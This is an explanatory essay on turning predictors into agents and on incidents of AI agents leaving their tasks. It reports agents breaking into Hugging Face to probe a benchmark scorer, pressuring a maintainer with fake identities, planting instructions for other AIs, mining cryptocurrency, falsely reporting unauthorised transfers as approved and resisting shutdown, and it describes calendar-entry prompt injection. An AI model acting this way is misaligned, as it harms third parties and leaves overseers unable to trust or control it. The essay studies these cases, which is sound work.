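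A disinterested predictor can still predict its own effects. In the bank example, it can work out that the bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if the system announces 5 per cent, and is certain to fail if it announces 100 per cent. Either forecast would be accurate if announced, so honesty doesn't determine which one to release. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to a *scaffold*, ordinary software around the predictor that follows rules people have written and checked. The rules can favour the safer forecast.

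The scaffold also compares the risk of harm from releasing an answer with the risk from withholding it. If it withholds the forecast, the bank has a 5 per cent risk of failure, and announcing 5 per cent doesn't change this. Announcing 100 per cent makes failure certain, so the scaffold would block that answer.

In other cases no forecast is self-consistent. Suppose a road has a 90 per cent chance of jamming if the announced risk is 50 per cent or less, and a 10 per cent chance if the announced risk is higher. The scaffold can then only look for the least wrong forecast, about 50 per cent, which is still 40 percentage points from the true risk.

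Another of their examples shows how a predictor could use honest-looking forecasts to steer an outcome. A number starts at zero and goes up or down by one at each step. The probability that it goes up is whatever the system announces, within a range from 25 to 75 per cent, so every forecast in this range is correct. A system that wanted the number to reach 10 could announce 75 per cent whenever it was below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it was above. The number would then rise by an average of 0.5 per step until it reached 10.

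Up and down are mirror images in this example, and the initial beliefs favour neither. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the predictor to treat them alike, so if it announces 75 per cent at −5, it must announce 25 per cent at 5. This rules out the strategy for reaching 10, which needs 75 per cent at both positions. The predictor could still pull the number towards zero from both sides, since zero is its own mirror image. In other cases, the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are, which Bengio and colleagues leave open.

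Their main theorem concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a predictor that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail. They group all possible predictors by how far they are from the ideal one. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase such a share. Then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

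Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny for harms that require many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan would succeed only if the predictor underestimated the danger in 40 separate questions, and a predictor with random errors had an even chance of underestimating it each time. The share of dangerous predictors would be 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion. If training made such predictors a thousand times more common, the risk would still be about one in a billion.

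This calculation treats the 40 errors as independent, but a neural network's errors often have a common cause. One false belief, for example that a certain technology is harmless, could produce all 40. The argument also depends on how large C is. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful effects, but the theorem assumes a limit on C and doesn't prove that a real training process would stay within it. They acknowledge that their requirement for training is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

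The theorem covers a narrow range of dangers. It leaves out honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, and interactions between several predictors. It measures risk by the best estimate one could make from the data, so it offers no protection against hazards the data don't reveal. The design is also incomplete, since Bengio and colleagues list what the data labelling must achieve but don't provide a finished method. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent built around the predictor would be safe.

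## Turning a passive predictor into an agent

Turning a good predictor into an agent takes very little extra code. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed this in the emails in which Karnofsky worked out his idea of a safe predictor. He described a two-line program that predicts what would happen given some data and a hypothetical action, then prints the prediction. He thought that if the program predicted as well as a person, but with better hardware and more data, it would already count as artificial general intelligence. He agreed that it would be very dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever they wanted. But he worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about anyone connecting it to another program.

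Tallinn replied that such a system is unstable, repeating a point from an earlier email. All anyone has to do is connect the predictor to a trivial "master" program, which could work like this:

1. Ask the predictor what each of several actions would lead to.
2. Score the predicted outcomes by some measure.
3. Carry out the action with the best score.
4. Add what happens next to the data, and start again.

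In Tallinn's example, a master program repeatedly queries the predictor about which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. The predictor still only predicts, but the two programs together have percepts, actions and a final goal.

Karnofsky compared his predictor to Google Maps, which doesn't drive a car unless someone connects the two. He called making that connection "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", but driverless taxis have since made the comparison less reassuring. When Tallinn asked whether adding the loop would be rather trivial, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", because a program that can only send packets might achieve less than a well-funded person. Tallinn also expected competing groups to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed but thought this hardly mattered, because whoever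 switched on such a predictor first would probably gain a decisive lead.

In a 2012 passage quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Karnofsky stated the difference between tools and agents more exactly. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers who can separate the calculation from the use of its result can always choose to display the result. But the same separation lets somebody else choose to execute the action, and this applies to any capable predictor, including Scientist AI.

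### The loop around a language model

A language model is a predictor of text. It receives a text and gives a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and calls the model again until the output is complete. The model can't open a file or book a room, so a scaffold has to do this for it:

1. The scaffold gives the model a text with instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools.
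2. The model produces more text, which may include a tool request in an agreed format.
3. The scaffold recognises the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text.
4. The scaffold calls the model again with the longer text. It stops when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

Suppose a user asks such an agent to move Friday's book club to another evening next week when the library's meeting room is free.

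| Turn | Percept | Action (the model's output) | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request and the list of tools | A request for next week's room calendar | Fetches the calendar and adds it to the text |
| 2 | The calendar, with the room free on Wednesday and Thursday | A request to book Wednesday at seven | Submits the booking and adds the confirmation |
| 3 | The confirmation | A message that the club will meet on Wednesday | Shows the message to the user and stops |

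Each call to the model is passive. The model takes in text, returns text and keeps no memory of the call, so the history exists only in the growing text. But the whole system works in a closed loop, since a different calendar would have led to a different booking. The library's booking page is an effector, although the model is connected to it only through the scaffold.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, arrange systems of this kind by how much of the program's behaviour depends on the model's output:

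| Level | What the model's output determines |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing: the program just prints the output |
| Router | Which of several prepared paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which function the program runs, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | What the program does next, and whether it continues |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code the program runs |

Karnofsky's two-line program is a simple processor, and the book club agent is a multi-step agent. The same language model could be used at every level, so one can't tell from the model alone how agentic a system built with it will be.

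The agent's goal is harder to locate. In Tallinn's master program, the goal is an explicit measure, the amount of oxygen in the air. The book club scaffold has no such measure and runs whatever permitted tool the model requests. The immediate goal is in the instructions, since the same model and scaffold would cancel the meeting if the user asked for that.

But instructions alone aren't enough. A model that has learned only to predict web pages might continue the user's request as many web pages would, with a second request or replies from other club members. Developers train the model further to carry out requests, so its tendency to pursue a stated goal comes from that training. Training may also produce aims that aren't in the instructions, such as leaving other people's bookings alone, or aims that the developers never intended. Rewriting the instructions doesn't necessarily remove these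 aims.

The goal can also change during the task, because tool results enter the same text as the user's request. If someone hides an instruction in a calendar entry telling the agent to send out the club members' addresses, the model may follow it, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as hijacking.

### When a model learns from its own guesses

At each turn, the model also reads its own earlier outputs. A model trained on records of other people's behaviour may draw the wrong conclusions from these outputs. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. It correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens will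 contain the prize.

Now the model has to act in the expert's place. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. It then treats this choice as it would treat the expert's:

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1 or box 2, respectively, so they don't apply to a choice the model makes at random. Using them makes the model assign probability 1 to a guess that is wrong half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. The correct calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention, like switching on the pump by hand to see whether it drives the fan. It leaves out the 1 and the 0, so the probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at ½. The model then updates that probability based only on what it finds in the box.

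Percepts don't always correct the mistake. In another of Ortega and colleagues' examples, the best of five slot machines pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Suppose a model imitating the expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3, rather than another given machine, is the best by three (0.25 against 0.75). But if the model also treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies these odds by six (0.6 against 0.1), so the losing play doubles them overall.

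Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 plays in which the model made this mistake. In one, it played the same bad machine 19 times and won only five times in all. In another, it mostly played a different bad machine. When they had the model ignore the evidence from its own choices, it mostly played the best machine in the second half of all three runs.

Something similar can happen in text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who write that Maxwell is the author usually know it, so the model may continue as if its guess were a fact. The book club agent could make the same mistake by writing that Wednesday is free without checking the calendar.

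The effect is small when the percepts reveal what the expert knew. If the model can see into the boxes, its choice gives it no further evidence about where the prize is. When the percepts don't reveal what the expert knew, a larger model or more records of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the expert perfectly.

### Training on the results of acting

One remedy is to train the model in situations that its own actions produce. In Ortega and colleagues' method, the model predicts what an expert would do and then acts on that prediction. The expert then reveals what she would have done, and training raises the probability the model gives to that action. So the model learns what the expert would do next, even if its last guess was wrong.

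This requires an expert who is present and knows the hidden facts. Recordings aren't enough, because once the model departs from a recording, nobody knows what the expert would have done next. Another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a case where the prize was somewhere else. Lampinen and colleagues' network learned to experiment from recordings alone, but the expert in those recordings had to discover the causal links through its own experiments, so the recordings included the evidence behind each choice.

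Douglas and colleagues show that a model can also improve without an expert, by training on its own attempts and their results. They tested this with a padlock that had 15 switches. The correct positions of ten switches were always the same, while those of the other five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so they opened the lock without trying several combinations. A small model trained on these games predicted that the lock would open once it had set the last switches, although it was guessing. They then trained the model on its own games, with the failures marked as failures. The gap between its predictions and the truth, by one measure, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still opened the lock about as often as before, roughly one time in six, but it was much better at identifying its failures.

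Douglas and colleagues also found another fault: a model can underestimate what it could achieve. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time, and anything else loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually choose a heart in a later round, so only a third of the winners started with a diamond.

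People can turn this model into a player by having it continue the record of a game that ends in a win. It starts with a diamond only a third of the time because it chooses as if a random player were going to make the remaining moves, although it would always complete the sequence itself after a diamond. Repeatedly training it on its own winning games raises the share that start with a diamond to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths, and so on towards one. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeating this step leads to an optimal policy in any finite game of this type, provided that the first model gives every action a nonzero probability.

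The training that corrects these faults also makes a predictor better at pursuing a goal. This training is close to what Bengio and colleagues rule out for a disinterested predictor, because it favours outputs for the results they bring about. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes leave the faults in place to limit what an agent can do. They experimented with small models and simple games, and had not tested the idea on full-scale language models.

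*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a related weakness in language models on long tasks. In its experiments, a model has to look up numbers in a dictionary and keep a running total over many turns. Models made more errors when the text already contained their own errors. One possible reason is that earlier mistakes suggest a careless author, and a good predictor of text continues in the same style. Asking the models to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. Showing them only the most recent turns helped a lot, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on anything earlier.

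According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models in these experiments were as vulnerable as smaller ones, but the effect disappeared when models wrote out their reasoning before answering. A few lines of scaffold code can therefore turn a predictor into an agent, but how long the agent keeps pursuing its goal depends on the model's training and on the information the scaffold gives it.

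### Whether tools can compete with agents

If turning a tool into an agent is easy, it matters whether people have a strong reason to do it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that they do, partly because users want results more than advice. A driver who asks for directions wants to reach a destination, and would rather not have to drive. Human oversight also slows a fast system down. If a human overseer takes up half the time of each trading decision, even making the program infinitely fast can only double the overall speed.

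Human help may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves suggested by several programs. The essay reports that from about 2007, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square.

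The essay also argues that agents become more intelligent, partly because they can choose their own data. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, first learned to predict human moves, which was enough to play at a professional level. It surpassed people only after playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game had reached. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a system that learns only from records of their actions may not learn how to respond after making one. The essay acknowledges that systems that learn by acting are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

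By contrast, Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI development does not have to lead to general agents. People value AI for particular services, such as translating a text, designing a spacecraft or driving a car, and no single service needs every ability. Services that develop new services are enough to cover all needs. AI could then speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself, because the system that develops a product is separate from the product. Engineers can test each component, limit what information it receives and have independent systems check its work. Drexler concludes that a general agent that modifies itself would offer "no compelling value" in comparison.

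The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Drexler counts agents with limited tasks among his services, so a driverless taxi fits both his picture and the essay's, but he denies that anyone needs a single agent with open-ended goals. He concedes that his services would make such an agent easier to build, and that someone will probably build one unless others prevent it. He also concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Services that are safe individually might behave like a dangerous agent when people connect them.

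Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the essay's prediction that people would adopt agents. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent, so adoption doesn't yet show that agents are worth more than tools to most companies.

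Agents can also complete much longer tasks than before. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours.

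Small gains in reliability can have this effect. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99 and can't recover from errors, it completes 100 steps 37 per cent of the time. Raising the probability to 0.999 increases this to 90 per cent. But if an agent succeeds half the time, somebody still has to check which attempts succeeded. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that even among successful four-to-eight-hour tasks by OpenAI's agents, more than half had needed human intervention.

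So far, Drexler has been right that useful agents mostly work on limited tasks that people set. But he expected developers to combine many specialised components, and one general language model can now book a room, write a program and search the web inside the same loop. This makes his separate tests and limits harder to apply. None of these figures compares an agent with an equally capable tool on the same task, so they don't show how much performance people would give up by staying with tools.

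### How much autonomy to allow

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at Hugging Face, argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, by which they mean systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They collected descriptions of AI agents from research, product marketing, surveys and news reports, and considered how each level of autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits, such as efficiency and help for users, grow with autonomy, but risks grow too, because errors accumulate over many steps and each additional connection gives an agent more ways to do damage. For example, an agent given access to a bank account to shop for its user could also empty the account.

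Mitchell and colleagues argue mainly against moving from multi-step agents to agents that write their own code. Developers choose a multi-step agent's functions and can leave out, for example, any function that contacts third parties. An agent that can write and run new code may create the missing function itself. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify this risk. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

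According to Mitchell and colleagues, supporters of full autonomy reply that it could compensate for human error and irrationality, and that general AI, which might have to be autonomous, could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. The history of advanced chess gives some support to the point about human error. A person who approves hundreds of actions a day may also stop reading them, and so approve them without really controlling them. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over general AI, but their study didn't measure how well human control works.

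The ability to write code is also an imperfect way to classify agents. A programming agent that routinely writes and runs new code on a computer with no network connection can do less harm than a multi-step agent with a payment card and a fixed list of functions. Mitchell and colleagues' phrase "beyond predefined constraints" allows for this, but constraints don't appear in their table of levels. An agent's possible effects, and whether anyone can undo them, seem a better guide to how much supervision it needs.

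Supervision based on that test would also slow agents down less. In the book club example, only the booking changes anything outside the conversation, so the user could approve that one action and let the agent read the calendar without approval. This works less well when an agent takes thousands of consequential actions, or when nobody can tell in advance which actions will matter.

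## What AI agents have done to get information and resources

In 2025 and 2026, several AI agents went far outside their limited tasks to get information, login credentials or computing power. An agent might do this because it has a final goal of its own, or because it is repeating a habit that was rewarded in training, such as trying every possible route to a passing score. Its instructions may also be unclear about what it is allowed to do, or the people running a test may have made a mistake, such as setting a task that no permitted action could complete. These explanations can combine. For example, a faulty test may create an opportunity that the agent then takes out of habit.

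### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests hacking skills. Each agent received a program with a flaw and had to exploit that flaw to obtain hidden text called a flag. It was instructed to use only this flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. Within a week, about 700 agents had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

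In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They found that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both of which study AI risks.

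Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as instructed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs, the intended flaw can't produce the flag. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they downloaded software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages there for others. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

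Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have got perfect scores just by submitting the flags they had calculated. Knowing how the scorer worked would have helped them greatly, and much of what they did next was an attempt to find this out.

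The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so no agent could watch its own scoring. One agent suggested leaving behind a small program that would report to the message board when the scorer ran. This could ruin the result of the agent that tried it, and only other agents could benefit from what it revealed. The agent that suggested the experiment prepared a program but deleted it minutes before submitting. It reasoned that it was already more than 90 per cent sure of the calculated flag, and that the experiment had a more than 10 per cent chance of spoiling its run. Other agents went ahead, and one agent's program reported part of the command that started the scorer.

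The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of earlier test runs. On 10 July, one found working login credentials left exposed on the internet. By the following afternoon, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at this stage took part. They reached private database records and code repositories, but found nothing that helped them fool the scorer.

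### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had AI programs classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
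| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of these agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 per cent were mainly trying to find solutions or records of other runs. Two thirds also showed an interest in resources that might be useful later. These numbers are uncertain because the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although it was one of the two models they were investigating.

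Ambiguous instructions explain little of this behavior, because the agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One acknowledged this but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few agents showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to gain access to something). Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

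The faulty test explains more of the agents' behaviour, because impossible tasks gave them a reason to look for other ways to pass and the shared software store let them work together. But an agent could also have reported that its task was impossible, and the test set-up doesn't explain why so many agents carried on after recognising that they had gone too far.

Each agent may have had the final goal of getting a passing score. This fits most of the behaviour, but some agents risked their own scores to run experiments for the others. In one case, other agents urged an agent with a very large remaining budget to end its run early for an experiment. It agreed, reasoning that its own chances of passing were probably close to zero anyway. An agent that cared only about its own score would have gained nothing by agreeing, even though it had little to lose.

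Training may explain this willingness to help. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the agents may have treated requests on the message board as instructions. OpenAI has also said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If using the boards improved the agents' scores, training would have strengthened the habit. Wijk and colleagues couldn't test this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced it.

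### How often agents left the task in British tests

The Hugging Face investigation started from agents that had already joined the message board, so it is weak evidence of how often agents leave their tasks. Better evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it ran seven models a total of 122 times on simulated computer networks, where an agent has to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet against real people and organisations, across 10 of the 122 runs.

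| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. Agents also sent malicious files to real people and hid instructions where other AI systems might find and follow them. One agent left accounts and materials for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used them.

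The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the tests. But AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

Agents left the task in about 8 per cent of all runs and 21 per cent of the runs with Mythos 5. These percentages don't measure how often the same models would do this in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. The agents therefore did not break out of AISI's sandboxes, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes. The ten runs are also not independent observations, since most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort and some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. The figures also don't show whether the other five models were less inclined to leave the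 task or just less able to.

Unclear instructions may have contributed more here than at OpenAI. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with safety training didn't need to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the limits of the task. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution, so the mistake can't fully explain the behavior.

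AISI also can't say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. If an agent thought the maintainer was a character in the test, its lies would be weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it knew was real.

AISI's explanation is that the agents were trying to complete their assigned task. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", a name that suggests a wish granted in a way nobody wanted. On this view, the agents had the goal that people gave them, and the problem was how they pursued it. This is the simplest reading of the AISI runs, because every action AISI describes could plausibly have helped the agent or another agent solve the challenge.

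### Cryptocurrency mining on Alibaba's servers

The purpose of an agent's behaviour is less clear in a case at Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team there trained ROME, a language model for programming and other tasks that take many steps. During reinforcement learning, the model attempted such tasks in a restricted environment. The company's firewall detected a burst of suspicious activity from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal parts of the network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining (doing calculations in return for digital money).

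The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They found in the logs that the agent itself had started the steps that led to the traffic. In one episode, it had opened a connection that could give an outside computer access to the server. It had also diverted processors to cryptocurrency mining. None of the prompts contained instructions to do this, and the tasks didn't require it.

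The paper therefore supports the claim that an agent in training used computing power for mining without anyone asking it to. But its brief account leaves out how many episodes involved mining, how much money the mining brought in and where the money went, and it doesn't reproduce the logs.

The paper calls these events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. Money is useful for almost any goal, but this is a case of instrumental convergence only if the agent wanted the money for something, and the account doesn't describe it spending any or planning to. A habit learned from rewards isn't an obvious explanation either, because mining didn't help to complete the tasks that training rewarded.

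ROME may instead have reproduced something from the huge amount of code it was trained on. A package it installed could also have contained a hidden mining program. In that case, the agent would have started the mining without choosing to, and the logs would still show that its actions led to the traffic. The published details don't show which explanation is right, so the case is better evidence that training environments can leak than that ROME wanted resources.

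### Agents in ordinary use

Similar things have happened on a much smaller scale outside tests and training. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* describes a software developer in Melbourne who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. The agent replied that it already had. While testing what the booking system would let it do, it had cancelled the booking of the person at the top of the list, and it couldn't undo the cancellation.

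The gym's software did not check whether users were cancelling their own bookings. The request was also ambiguous, since "can you move me up?" could be a question or an instruction. The agent may have cancelled someone else's booking to find out whether it could, since trying was the simplest way to learn that.

The same article reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations with AI systems and found 698 incidents in which a system acted against its user's intentions or concealed what it had done. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over five months, while general online discussion of the subject rose only 1.7-fold, so growing public interest probably doesn't account for the whole increase. But people are more likely to share a conversation in which something went wrong, so these numbers can't be used to estimate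 how common such incidents are among all users.

Outsiders can rarely determine why an agent did what it did. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes Manifold Security's list of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator had not intended. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures gave the full root cause, and 12 per cent named the exact model and version.

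### What controlled experiments add

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-like tasks on a simulated computer. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because its team has run out of credits. The official route is to reduce the service's needs and request more money. The shortcut is to take credits from another team without the required approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to submit a job from somebody else's account or to disable the controls that would shut a machine down. The prompts never mentioned the shortcuts, so the agents had to find them.

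Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times. This gave 1,680 runs in total, or 210 for each version in the table. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 per cent).

| Version | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: the shortcut is forbidden and the official route works | 1.9% |
| Baseline, but someone is watching | 2.9% |
| Baseline, but the rules are vague | 6.7% |
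| Baseline, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Success is critical and the prompt adds an existential framing | 1.4% |
| The shortcut is permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| The shortcut is permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| The shortcut is forbidden and the official route is blocked | 17.6% |

Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, increasing the number of runs with the shortcut from 4 to 37. This fits what happened at OpenAI and AISI, where many agents couldn't complete their tasks as intended, or believed they couldn't. Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. Even with the official route blocked, most agents didn't take the shortcut. For example, when GPT-5.5 couldn't get enough credits for the cloud service, it reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. But GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department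 would sort it out later.

When the shortcut was permitted, agents used it 17 times in the version where it helped with the task and once in the version where it didn't, so they weren't just trying every tool they came across. But this comparison doesn't show whether they were pursuing a final goal or following a habit, since training that rewards completed tasks could produce a habit of using whatever helps to complete them.

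Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The other six models took it in at most 6.5 per cent of their runs. The three tasks about cloud credits, software deployment and a machine due for shutdown produced 73 of the 86 cases. These differences between models and tasks are hard to reconcile with the idea that all capable agents have an equally strong general tendency to seek resources.

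Misunderstood instructions don't explain most of the cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the transcripts and confirmed that 83 of the 86 were shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 74 of these, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant rules or another document that stated the limits, though this doesn't prove that it took the contents into account. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding the agent of the rules reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving it an official way to report that it was stuck. An agent determined to get resources would probably not have given up so easily, but a reminder didn't always prevent the shortcut.

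Some agents also misreported what they had done. For example, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer of credits as approved by the finance department. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't regard such statements as proof of deliberate deception. They found no sign that the models were carrying out coherent plans against their users, and they noted that their experiment observed the agents' behaviour, not their goals. The experiment also didn't test instrumental convergence directly, which would require giving agents many different final goals and seeing whether they sought the same resources.

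Earlier experiments on shutdown found much higher rates. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and warned them that their computer was about to shut down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer more questions. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes such behaviour to a system pursuing a task with tools and some awareness of its situation, rather than to a survival instinct.

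*Revisiting the shutdown problem* is more sceptical. It accepts that the study gives some evidence that some models resist shutdown in some situations. But continuing with maths problems does no significant harm, and the paper suggests that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. An instruction to finish the problems also conflicts with a shutdown notice unless somebody says which takes priority. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who found that ambiguity in the instructions could explain much of the resistance.
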